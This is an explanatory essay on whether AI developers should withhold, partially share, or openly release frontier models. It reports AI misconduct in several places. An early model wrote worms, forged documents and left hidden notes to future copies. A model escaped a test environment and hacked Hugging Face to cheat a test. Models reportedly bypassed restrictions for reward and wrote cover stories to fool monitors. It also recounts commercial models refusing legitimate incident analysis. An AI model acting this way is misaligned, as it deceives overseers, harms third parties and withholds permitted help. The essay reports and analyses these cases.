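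Second, norms could shut out researchers with less power. Reviewers might exaggerate the harms of work by marginalised people and block it, and newcomers in countries with little AI research might not know the rules. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute feared that such exclusion would discourage research and lead people to rebuild systems in secret without proper controls. It was writing mainly about conferences and journals, and the analogy is incomplete because a developer that withholds its own model doesn't stop anyone else from publishing. But if withholding became an accepted duty, established companies could condemn a small group's release as reckless, and the group might lack the money or contacts to show that its model was safe.

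Selective access raises the same concern more directly. Among the first partners in Project Glasswing were Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which are also among Anthropic's main suppliers of computing power. They could secure their products months before smaller competitors. Including them makes sense because enormous numbers of people depend on their software. Anthropic estimated in June that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. But a rule that favours organisations where an attack would do the most damage will nearly always favour the largest ones, even if the people applying it don't intend that.

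Anthropic acknowledged that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced security tools, at a time when about 200 organisations had Mythos Preview or were about to get it. Regulators could also be left out. CMS reported that it was unclear whether the European Commission's AI Office had received access to the model, although European companies and public services use the same operating systems and browsers as everyone else.

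The Montreal AI Ethics Institute proposed two remedies for publishers that a developer could adapt. Publishers would keep a public list of the papers they rejected and the reasons, and anyone who suspected discrimination could appeal to a second committee. A developer that gives only selected partners access to a model could publish its criteria for access and the number and kinds of applicants it refused, and let someone outside the sales and product teams hear appeals. It could leave out applicants' names, since attackers could use a list of organisations that had asked for help with their security and failed to get it.

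## Whom withholding delays

A developer that withholds a model delays only the people who can't get the same ability some other way. An intelligence agency may already have a comparable model, and a well-funded criminal group may be able to steal or copy one. A hospital's security team probably has no other way to get one, and neither does a teenager who would attack the hospital for fun if the tools were easy to get, so withholding the model delays both.

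The agency has an adequate substitute, meaning another model or method that gives it the same specified ability as the withheld model. A release decision therefore depends partly on who has such substitutes, how soon others will get them, and what each group would do with the ability.

### When publication helps defenders

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) points out that publishing a discovery helps an attacker only if the attacker can use it and would not have obtained it anyway. The people who gain most are in a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to apply the discovery but not to make it themselves. Publishing a model's weights also helps people who could not have paid to train the model.

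Defenders gain from publication only if a good defence exists and they can spread it. Software flaws usually meet both conditions, since engineers can often write a fix within weeks and send it out automatically. Other weaknesses are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the locks. Criminals who imitated a chief executive's voice on the telephone exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which a software update can't change.

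AI often imitates people, so its misuse tends to exploit social habits of this kind. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They deliberately leave out other benefits of publication, such as economic growth.

Engineers can repair the software flaws that a model finds. Early access for defenders is therefore more useful with such a model than with one that helps people imitate voices or make a virus for which there is no vaccine.

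Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should ask which decision they would want "rolled out across the whole field", instead of asking whether somebody else will soon publish the same thing.

### Marginal risk

The marginal risk of a release is the risk it adds to what people can already do with other models, search engines and older tools. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, propose estimating it in six steps:

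1. Name the threat, the likely attackers and their resources.
2. Establish how much of this harm already happens without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence of what the open model adds.
5. Consider how easily defenders could adapt.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

They applied these steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. Those six studies could not show by themselves that open models had increased the risk, though they weren't necessarily wrong. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) finds that most evaluations still don't systematically compare a model with the existing alternatives.

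The method can lead to opposite conclusions about two uses of the same technology. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the models too. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because open models had made such images much easier for non-experts to produce and no one could withdraw the models in use.

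The judgement about software flaws assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools than attackers, and that better models would not dramatically change the balance between them. By 2026 this was less certain. After a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures that October, the AI writer Nathan Lambert wondered in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* whether he had misjudged the danger, although he took reports of strained emergency security teams as a sign that the system was working.

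A low marginal risk can also be misleading when many developers release models in turn. If each of five models is 10% more capable than the best one already available, each release adds little, but together they raise the best available capability by 61%. And as Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge, their method isn't enough to determine whether a model should be released, because it leaves out the benefits of release and the drawbacks of withholding, and it can't account for dangers nobody has thought of.

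### A model with three groups

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, turns the question of substitutes into a mathematical model with three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can go looking for a substitute. Opportunistic adversaries attack only if access is cheap and easy. The defenders are many independent organisations and software maintainers. The developer can choose one of four policies:

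- controlled access, through a hosted service or for approved users only;
- a defender-first window, in which selected defenders have the model before its weights become public;
- immediate open weights with default safeguards, which skilled users can remove;
- immediate open weights with minimal restrictions.

When access to a model is controlled, an adversary or defender might build a substitute, steal the weights, distil the model, buy access through an intermediary, or wait for a rival or foreign developer to release something similar. Commey combines these routes into one constant rate for each group. If a group's rate is s per year, the chance that it still has no substitute after t years is e^(−st), and its average wait is 1/s years.

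The baseline rate is 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders. An adversary without a substitute therefore has about a 7.6% chance of getting one in any month, and a defender about 5.7%. Commey chose these rates as illustrations and did not estimate them from data.

Release gives everyone the ability at once. If having the ability counts as 1 and lacking it counts as 0, a group's expected gain from release at a given date is the probability that the group would still lack the ability then without release.

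| Group | Average wait for a substitute | Added by release after one year | Added after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 1.05 years | 0.39 | 0.06 |
| Defenders | 1.43 years | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Opportunists with no substitute | no end in sight | nearly 1 | nearly 1 |

So if both groups could use the model equally well, release would help defenders more, because they would otherwise have waited longer. This is the paper's best argument against withholding. If a state already has an adequate substitute, withholding the model does not delay that state and only deprives defenders.

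The calculation depends on which substitutes are counted. Commey includes releases by other developers, which Shevlane and Dafoe would leave out of the decision. If such releases contribute 0.5 of the adversaries' rate of 0.95, and theft, copying and the other routes contribute 0.45, a rule that stopped every developer from releasing would cut the rate to 0.45. The adversaries' average wait would more than double, to 2.2 years, and a release after one year would add 0.64 of a unit instead of 0.39. A government writing a rule for all developers does not have to take their behaviour as given, as a developer deciding alone must do with its rivals.

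### More help for defenders is not enough

Release can add more to defenders than to sophisticated adversaries and still do more harm than good. Suppose one unit of ability lets defenders prevent damage worth 10, sophisticated adversaries cause damage worth 10, and opportunists cause damage worth 2. After one year, release prevents damage worth 5.0 but causes damage worth 5.9, of which sophisticated adversaries cause 3.9 and opportunists 2.0. For release to break even, opportunists could cause damage worth no more than about 1.1 per unit, a ninth as much as sophisticated adversaries. Any lasting harm from being unable to recall the weights would lower that limit.

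Adversaries may also get more out of the same model. In Commey's baseline, the model is worth 1.10 units to adversaries and 0.95 to defenders, and after one year release adds nearly equal amounts, 0.43 for adversaries and 0.47 for defenders. If the model were worth more than about 1.3 times as much to adversaries as to defenders, release would help adversaries more. Defenders may also be the faster group. With rates of 0.2 for adversaries and 1.5 for defenders, release adds 3.7 times as much for adversaries as for defenders.

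Removable safeguards also work best against opportunists, because a casual attacker may give up when a model refuses. Commey assumes that default safeguards deter 62% of opportunistic misuse and make the model 13% less useful to defenders. The safeguards do nothing against sophisticated adversaries, but under these assumptions they still make an open release much less harmful.

With the baseline values, a defender-first window scores best, at −1.07 on the paper's welfare scale. Open weights with safeguards score −1.11, controlled access −1.46 and minimally restricted weights −1.96. Commey then tried 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs. Open weights with safeguards came first in 43.6% of them, the defender-first window in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimally restricted weights in 6.8%.

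These percentages depend heavily on the chosen ranges, so they are not the chances that each policy is right. Controlled access won in 7.7% of combinations with narrower ranges and 32.3% with wider ones. The wider ranges allow for more severe misuse and larger lasting losses, the possibilities that most worry advocates of withholding.

The paper is a preprint by a single author, who used AI tools to develop and revise the text and the code. Readers can check the main formulas by hand, so the larger weakness is that nobody has measured the inputs. The paper's model is also about open weights. It groups a public chatbot and an AI system offered only to a few vetted partners together as controlled access, so it can't show whether a developer should move from vetted partners to a public service. Such a move would probably give opportunists much less than a full unit, because the developer could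 keep its filters in place and block accounts.

### Whether a head start works

Under a defender-first policy, the selected defenders have the model from the first day, but they are protected only once they have repaired their systems. The head start works if they finish before their exclusive access ends and before adversaries find a substitute for the model.

Let m be the rate at which defenders finish, s the rate at which adversaries find a substitute, and T the length of the window in years. The chance that the defenders finish in a short interval dt at time t is m × e^(−mt) × dt. The chance that the adversaries still have no substitute at that time is e^(−st). Multiplying the two and adding up over the whole window gives

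∫₀ᵀ m × e^(−(m+s)t) dt = m/(m+s) × (1 − e^(−(m+s)T)).

This formula is Commey's Proposition 5 with different variable names. The fraction m/(m+s) is the chance that defenders would win a race with no time limit. The part in brackets is the chance that at least one side finishes before the window closes.

If defenders take three months on average, m is 4. With s = 0.95 and a window of half a year, the formula gives 0.81 × 0.92, or about 74%. In the other 26% of cases, either the adversaries find a substitute first (18%) or neither side finishes in time (8%).

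| Defenders' average time | Adversaries' average wait | Window | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 12.6 months | 6 months | 74% |
| 4.8 months | 12.6 months | 6 months | 60% |
| 4.8 months | 12.6 months | 20.6 months | 72% |
| 3 months | 6 months | 6 months | 63% |
| 2 years | 3 months | 12 months | 11% |

Three months is the fastest pace in Commey's main range, and 4.8 months is the baseline. The 20.6-month window scored best in the paper, but Commey advises against treating it as a recommendation because it is close to the preset two-year limit. In the last row, even an unlimited window would succeed only 11% of the time, so a long delay is of little use to defenders who work much more slowly than adversaries.

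The formula treats all the selected defenders as a single defender, but some will finish their repairs in a week and others never will. Organisations outside the programme are protected only if they use software that a member has repaired. A developer would therefore need to know what share of the exposed systems its partners cover. Project Glasswing's focus on widely used software helps increase that share.

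The model leaves out that defenders' progress can also help attackers, because a published repair shows where the flaw was. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page listing the research group's work on the subject, summarises an October 2026 test of GLM-5.3, an open-weight Chinese model. GLM-5.3 worked out attacks from Firefox repairs that the browser's developers had published but not yet sent to users, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per attack. Defenders therefore have not finished until users install the repair, and should keep the time between publication and installation as short as possible.

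### How long substitutes take in practice

Researchers have measured how far the best open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones, which gives a rough idea of when anyone could download something similar. They have not measured how long particular adversaries or defenders wait for a substitute.

Epoch AI compares models on an index that combines many tests. In May 2026 it put the average lag since January at four months, or 8 points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. That same month, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) judged the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind. Such estimates may differ partly because they use different tests. According to *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong post, public tests underestimate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones.

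The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in July 2026 that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier in cybersecurity (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). Epoch AI's Alexander Barry found a lag of six to seven months that October (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

| What was compared | Source | Lag of open weights |
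|---|---|---|
| General ability, 2025 | Epoch AI, October 2025 | about 3 months |
| General ability, since January 2026 | Epoch AI, May 2026 | 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, overall | CAISI, May 2026 | about 8 months |
| Cybersecurity, models from January to September 2025 | AISI, July 2026 | 6 to 10 months |
| Cybersecurity, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Cybersecurity, GLM-5.3 | Barry, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

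AISI's range of four to seven months may be slightly too low. On a simulated attack against a corporate network, DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model that was seven months older and had not been among the strongest at cybersecurity. DeepSeek V4 Pro therefore lagged the best closed models by more than seven months on that test. But it was very cheap to use, which matters most for opportunists. AISI estimated that a full attempt cost $1.19 at advertised prices, compared with about $85 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6.

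An average wait of six months corresponds to a rate of 2 a year, about twice Commey's figure for sophisticated adversaries. Using this rate in the formula lowers the chance of a successful half-year window from 74% to 63%. But a constant rate assumes a substitute may appear in the first week, whereas open-weight models have usually taken months to catch up. If the substitute arrived after exactly six months, defenders who take three months on average would have an 86% chance of finishing first.

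Open weights also cast doubt on the model's assumption that each group finds substitutes independently. When a developer publishes weights, adversaries and defenders can download them on the same day. The groups then differ in whether they can run them. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI recommends at least 64 specialised processors for its open-weight model Kimi K3, which would exclude most hospitals but not most governments. If sophisticated adversaries get substitutes sooner than defenders, it is probably because they have more hardware or can use other means, such as theft.

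A model can also be weaker than the best ones and still be good enough for a particular job. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Commey recounts that Hugging Face's staff asked commercial models to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. The models refused because the records contained real attack commands, so the staff used GLM-5.2 on their own servers. It was adequate for this task, although CAISI rated it significantly less capable in cybersecurity than the strongest closed US models. ORF Middle East's *The Hugging Face Hack* adds that whoever draws up a list of a few hundred approved organisations can't anticipate who will be attacked next.

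### How soon others matched Mythos Preview

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, no other model had completed AISI's simulated network attack. The policy group ARI wrote in *After Mythos* that several other developers would presumably have the same ability within weeks or months. By early May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had become the second model to complete such a simulation, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

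In June the best freely available model, GLM-5.2, completed only 11 of the simulation's 32 steps on average, half as many as Mythos Preview. The security writer Tom Uren was therefore premature when he argued that month, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that freely available models had caught up.

Kimi K3 came closer the following month. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it completed the whole simulation in one of ten attempts and averaged 17 steps. Four publicly released closed models had already completed it, and the best two did so in six and seven of ten attempts. Moonshot AI published Kimi K3's weights on 27 July, 111 days after Anthropic's announcement.

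A rival developer matched Mythos Preview on this test in about a month, and within four months anyone could download a model that occasionally matched it too. However, the test used a network with no staff or software defending it.

For a criminal, GPT-5.5 was a poorer substitute than its score suggests, because UK AISI and CAISI tested the closed US models with their filters off, while the public versions have them on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. If Anthropic's partners took three months on average to repair their systems, about 28% would have finished within a month, before GPT-5.5 matched the withheld model, and about 70% before Kimi K3's weights came out. The delay therefore probably protected much more against people who had to wait for open weights than against anyone who could get an unfiltered version of a rival's model.

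Withholding a model may also delay substitutes, because rivals can't distil a model they can't use. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 lagged in cybersecurity. A model distilled from a filtered service gets few examples of what the filters block. If that explanation is right, restricting a dangerous ability delays imitators as well as users.

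The advantage may not last. The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*, a report from November 2026, describes tests by the company Vals in which an open-weight DeepSeek model completed 73% of tasks on simulated networks. OpenAI's most advanced cybersecurity model, which only trusted partners can use, completed 81%. These results can't be compared directly with AISI's, which came from different tests.

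Because substitutes arrive at unpredictable times, Commey would tie a defender-first window to results, such as tested repairs and the share of important systems they protect, rather than to a date alone. The developer would review its decision if new foreign weights appeared, the cost of running a model fell sharply, or partners failed to install promised repairs. For example, if an adequate substitute appeared two months into a planned six-month window, the developer might immediately give the model to many more defenders, since the remaining four months would mostly delay them.

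## The case for release, and the problem of models used only inside

Withholding a model hurts defenders who can't get it. Patients, ordinary customers, researchers and governments may lose too, and their losses are the basis for four main arguments for keeping release as the default. Some people who favour release, such as Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, think others overstate the danger of AI. But some of the most forceful advocates expect AI to become extremely dangerous, and they worry that a withheld model usually stays in use inside the company that built it.

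### The benefits people go without

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Even a short delay can mean that some people die who would otherwise have been cured.

Suppose a new treatment would save 10,000 lives a year, and withholding a model for seven weeks delays the treatment by the same amount. About 1,350 people would die because of the delay. If releasing the model could lead to an attack that kills a million people, the delay prevents more deaths than it causes only if it lowers the probability of the attack by at least 0.13 percentage points. A developer that withholds a model to be safe may therefore cause more deaths than it prevents if the delay barely reduces the risk.

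A delay in general release rarely delays a treatment by the same amount. Drug research needs fairly few expert users, and a developer can give them the model without giving it to everyone. Years of clinical trials then follow. People who favour release can reply that nobody knows in advance who will find the most valuable uses. This is persuasive for everyday work such as teaching or writing software, where millions of people each gain a little, but less so for medicine. In both cases people lose only the difference between the withheld model and the best one they can already use.

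Huang makes a related argument about the burden of proof. According to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed*, he called fears about the most advanced models a distraction and no reason for regulation. He also said that "we have to shut the labs down" if the models prove unsafe, and that developers would face "incredible" civil and criminal liability for any damage. If he is right about liability, developers already have a strong reason to be careful, and the public shouldn't have to wait for further proof. But a company can't pay for damage that exceeds its assets, and shutting a lab after a catastrophe doesn't help the victims. Huang also has a commercial interest in the question, since Nvidia sells chips to AI developers.

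### Learning from use

OpenAI calls its version of the second argument "iterative deployment". The company releases a model, watches how people use it, corrects the faults they find, and applies what it learns to the next, stronger model. In a February 2023 essay, Sam Altman added that society adapts better to a series of moderate steps than to one sudden leap.

In April 2025, for example, an OpenAI update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT flatter its users and agree with them too readily. The company's standard tests before launch had looked good, although a few expert testers had felt something was slightly off. Users noticed almost immediately, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

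Flattery is an easy fault to learn from because users can see it, have reason to complain, and usually suffer no lasting harm. Someone who gets a model's help with a weapon won't report it, and a customer may not notice that an agent has put a security flaw into a program. If the first failure is a catastrophe, developers learn about the fault too late to prevent the harm. Critics can add that a developer could learn much of this from a few thousand selected testers without exposing everyone to the risk.

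The fullest case against withholding is *Beware delaying public deployment*, a mid-2026 AI Futures Notes blog post. It guesses that access for selected partners misses most of the benefits of public release, and warns that delays can make later releases more dangerous. If a developer withholds three generations of a model and then releases the fourth, the public has to adapt to four steps at once. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) points out in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* that the capability gap between internal and public models grows when progress speeds up, even if the delay in months stays the same. If research doubles in speed, a four-month lead is as large as an eight-month lead was before.

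This is a good argument for releasing models often and in small steps. It is a much weaker argument for releasing the first model with a new catastrophic ability, which is when advocates of withholding most want to wait.

### What outsiders can examine

Anyone who can use a model can test it and publish the results without asking the developer. Kwon and Casper observed that nobody outside the company can do this with a purely internal system. AI Futures Notes argues that public release also shows people how capable AI has become. It cites *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which a company and a few officials watch rapid progress while the public uses models that are months behind, and this gap contributes to a weak response.

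But outsiders can examine a model before its release if the developer invites them. BNN Bloomberg's *New AI model left hidden notes for itself* (2025) reports that Apollo Research, an independent institute, tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and recommended against deploying it. The model had tried to write self-spreading computer worms, forge legal documents and leave hidden notes to future copies of itself, although Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice. Anthropic published Apollo's conclusions and added safeguards to the version it released. Members of the public could not have given this warning because they had no access to the model until after the release decision.

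Charnock and colleagues also describe a company inviting an outsider to test its internal defences. David Rein, who works at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic and OpenAI have also given British and American government testers non-public versions of their filters. The testers found ways around them, including "universal jailbreaks", which work on many kinds of forbidden request. The companies used the results to strengthen the filters.

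Invited examiners depend on the company's goodwill, though. In 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to what employees have. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi writes that the evaluators are not getting everything the promise implied, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. A company can also choose examiners it thinks are unlikely to report anything unwelcome.

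Many people might need access. *Model access for third parties*, a post on LessWrong, lists groups that work on defence against cyberattacks and biological weapons, groups developing ways to verify what AI hardware is doing, and perhaps government institutes. Access may become easier to provide. The post also argues that companies will want systems that stay secure even if an adversary gets an employee's access, and that such systems would make it safer to let outsiders retrain a model. If that happens, the case for releasing a model just so experts can study it will weaken.

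### Power in one company

If a company keeps the best model for itself, nobody else can use it for research, planning or business. Patel fears that this could produce an extreme concentration of power inside the leading AI company. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers in 2025 and found some support for this concern. More of the researchers expected companies to keep models that automate AI research for internal use than expected companies to release them.

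David Sacks worries more about the state. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They’ve Built Something So Dangerous* (2026), an article on a partisan website, reports that he has accused Anthropic's allies, whom he calls "safetyist", of wanting the state to control every AI model and chip. It also mentions the charge that companies disclose alarming incidents partly to keep competitors out. Sacks and Patel disagree about much, but both would object to a rule that left the strongest models with a few approved organisations.

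A serious disadvantage of wider access is that other developers can use a released model to automate their own research, or distil it. AI Futures Notes calls this plausibly the biggest downside of public deployment, because it brings dangerous AI closer and shrinks the lead that the top developer might have used to work on safety. The post and Patel both suggest that the public version of a model could refuse to help with the most advanced AI research.

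That restriction would remove much of the disadvantage and much of the benefit. If a company can use its model to automate AI research while its customers can use their version only for office work, the company keeps the ability that matters most for its power. A restricted release would probably inform the public more than it would redistribute power.

The four arguments also support different kinds of release:

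| Argument | Selected partners | Hosted service for everyone | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost benefits | Enough for some expert uses | Enough for most uses | Adds uses that need privacy or no connection |
| Learning from use | Some lessons | Best suited, since the developer can see faults and repair them | The developer sees little and can't repair copies |
| Outside scrutiny | Only by people the developer invites | Anyone can test behaviour | Anyone can also retrain the model and study its inner workings |
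| Spreading power | Very little | Some, but the developer can refuse or cut off customers | The most, because nobody can take the model back |

Only the argument about power strongly favours open weights, and it does so for the same reason that open weights are dangerous. The other three arguments mostly support a hosted service, so someone can accept those three and still oppose publishing the weights of a very capable model.

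### Withheld from the public, used by the company

Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Claude Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before its announcement. This matches the dates of its internal release, 24 February 2026, and its announcement, 7 April. Anthropic published the system card for a restricted public version of a model in this class on 9 June, so its staff had access about fifteen weeks before the public.

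Internal use before release is normal. Pistillo finds signs of it in the system cards for Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Anthropic seems to have benefited considerably from using Mythos Preview internally. Charnock and colleagues cite the company's statements that staff used the model widely late in its development, and that it made them four times as productive on average.

This complicates Anthropic's account of what it lost by withholding the model. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, quotes an October post in which Amodei said that holding Mythos back from February to June had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Anthropic gave up sales and the chance to have the best model on the market. But its own researchers went on using the model, so it kept any lead they gained from it.

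Unreleased models can also harm people who have never had access to them. Freedom Bunker reports that OpenAI admitted a combination of its models, including a more capable unreleased one, escaped from a test environment in July and broke into Hugging Face to cheat on a test. Hugging Face wasn't a customer for the unreleased model and hadn't agreed to take part. The attack would still have happened if OpenAI had decided never to release that model.

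The incident occurred during testing, which a developer must do before it can responsibly decide whether to release a model or use it internally. Withholding a model doesn't avoid this risk. The developer has to isolate the tests better, weaken the model, or not train it at all.

### The dispute of November 2026

On 24 November Mills reported in Axios that more than two dozen unnamed people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI had described growing doubts about releasing the companies' strongest models. The sources said advances in reasoning had made unreleased models difficult, "if not impossible", to contain or control in internal tests.

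The sources gave two main reasons. The first is reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards a model for passing tests. As models improve, they get better at earning the reward in ways the developer didn't intend, such as bypassing a safety restriction that keeps their score down. The second is that researchers have relied on a model's written reasoning to catch it breaking rules, but the most advanced internal models reportedly hide some of their reasoning or write a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them.

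People at the two companies and in the wider research community were debating at least three options:

- Keep future frontier models for internal use only.
- Keep the models inside but sell some of their abilities through narrower products for business, science and mathematics.
- Stop training new models.

Narrow products would bring back some of the revenue a company would lose by using a model only internally, and both companies first released their models with the strongest cybersecurity skills in a similar way. But neither narrow products nor internal use deals with a model that staff can't control. Researchers warned that even internal testing and use carry risks, according to Business Today. Only the third option avoids the risks from the next model altogether, and even that leaves the existing ones in place.

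An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and that the company's responsibility starts in training and includes its own use of models. In their replies, neither spokesperson confirmed or denied that staff had lost control of a model in tests.

Much of the account remains unverified. Readers can't tell how many sources worked at each company, how many had used the models, or how many supported each option. The article doesn't describe the tests in which control was "impossible". It also reports that employees fear executives will choose profit over safety, and IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* notes that it includes no response from an executive. The unnamed employees may know more than anyone else, but they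 may also be the most worried members of a large staff.

Some of the claims have other support. At least one unreleased model helped produce a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which outside experts have checked. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, a released model, reported that it was sometimes better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its reasoning. These facts make it more plausible that monitoring is getting harder, but they don't show that the companies' best models are beyond control.

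Politicians responded quickly to the article. IBTimes UK reports that Representative Greg Casar wanted the public to hear directly from the employees, and that Senator Brian Schatz called it "absolutely indefensible" to delay action until the following year. Testimony under oath could settle some open questions if the employees were free to discuss confidential tests.

Six days later, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Tech Trenches describes a narrower step, a hold on some newer models until Anthropic improves its filters against misuse. Either way, the company had at least temporarily adopted something like the first option, though not necessarily for the reasons the employees gave. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model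 over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic also postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, and that Amodei said no specific incident had prompted this.

### Safe enough to use but not to release

AI Futures Notes argues that a decision about release comes too late to prevent the worst outcome. Its reasoning has four steps:

1. A company uses an AI system internally to build a more capable successor.
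2. The first system influences the successor's goals, for example through the training data it writes or the code it changes.
3. If the first system has harmful goals, or secretly serves a few people in the company, the successor may inherit them.
4. The company tests the successor before release, but the successor may by then be able to hide its goals, escape, or persuade people to release it.

The catastrophe might happen only after the successor's public release, but the best chance to prevent it was in the first step. The post therefore recommends that developers not delay public deployment unless they also slow development and internal deployment. This advice depends heavily on the premise that an AI system can do AI research with little human checking. If people design the successor and review the important changes, the first system has fewer chances to shape it.

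Patel says a company that withholds a model and then uses it to build the next one is like someone who thinks a pit bull is too dangerous for the park and leaves it at home with a baby. He argues that the problems a developer must solve before public release are a subset of those it must solve before letting a model build its successor. He reasons that if monitors can't catch a model helping a customer with a weapon, they can't be trusted to catch a group of agents planting flaws in the next model's training.

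That argument is convincing for a model's own misconduct. If GPT-6.1 Astra was likely to exceed its instructions and misreport its work, OpenAI had at least as much reason to worry about it in a training cluster as in a customer's office. The argument is less convincing for misuse. If a model behaves well with honest users but a determined criminal can trick it, it is much more dangerous when millions of strangers can use it than when only a few hundred vetted researchers can. Anthropic could therefore consistently think that Mythos Preview was too dangerous to release but safe enough to use internally, as long as it had good reason to trust its staff and the model's own conduct.

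Amodei has proposed a law that would restrict internal use directly. For an initial 60 to 90 days, a developer could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve the abilities of future ones, and an agency could extend the wait. Patel would add a requirement that the model be available to the public throughout this period, for at least 90 days. The public version could block help with weapons, cyberattacks and advanced AI research.

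Under Patel's rule, if the 90 days had begun with the restricted public version of Mythos on 9 June, Anthropic could not have started using the model to build successors until 7 September. The wait would have been longer if the days had to be consecutive, because the US government suspended access later in June. Without the rule, Anthropic could have started at any time after 24 February, more than six months earlier. The rule would give developers a strong reason to publish a usable version quickly. It might also encourage them to release a model before its safeguards were ready, so the rule would need to set a minimum standard for safeguards.

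Anthropic has adopted a voluntary wait of 14 days. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates that keeping to this wait throughout a period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and that a 60–90 day wait for all developers would delay it by about two months. Both figures are medians from a model with very wide uncertainty. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project and wants a much longer slowdown.

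Outsiders can't easily check whether Anthropic keeps its promise. Tech Trenches objects that the 14-day rule exempts work on safety and security, and that Anthropic itself decides what counts as such work and what counts as work on capabilities. The same experiment can be both, as when a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful. Independent evaluators inside the company could review how it classifies such projects, but only if they have access to the records.

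### What the law requires inside the company

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from their own use of frontier models, and to send the state summaries of these assessments, normally every three months. The law doesn't require developers to get the state's permission before using a model internally. Charnock and colleagues point out that it also doesn't specify what a developer should disclose about its internal deployments.

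According to AI Futures Notes, SB 53 also requires a developer with over $500 million in annual revenue to publish a report when it releases a model, covering the model's catastrophic risks, its evaluations and the role of outside evaluators. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect at the start of 2027, contains the same requirement. A developer that never releases a model may therefore never have to publish such a report on it. The public would know the company's general rules for internal use, while the state would receive confidential summaries.

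Maheshwari and colleagues interpret SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI as all requiring plans for managing the risks of internal use, and reports on safeguards and remaining risks. The EU code is voluntary and calls for companies that sign it to describe how they have used a model and expect to use it, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. It also lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk.

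Pistillo calls it an open question whether the EU AI Act itself covers internal deployment, and sets out the arguments on both sides. They are mainly about Article 2, which defines the law's scope.

The Act applies to companies that put AI systems "into service" in the EU, which it defines to include a company's own use. It also applies to organisations in the EU that use AI systems, and to foreign companies whose systems produce output that people use in the EU. A developer whose Paris staff use an unreleased model could fall under the first two provisions. A developer that runs the model only in California might fall under the third if, for example, it used the model to write software for European customers.

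However, Article 2(6) exempts models and systems that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service. A developer could argue that a model that only helps build its successor is a research tool. This argument is weaker if the model also writes contracts for the legal department or if the developer always meant to sell it, because research is then not its sole purpose.

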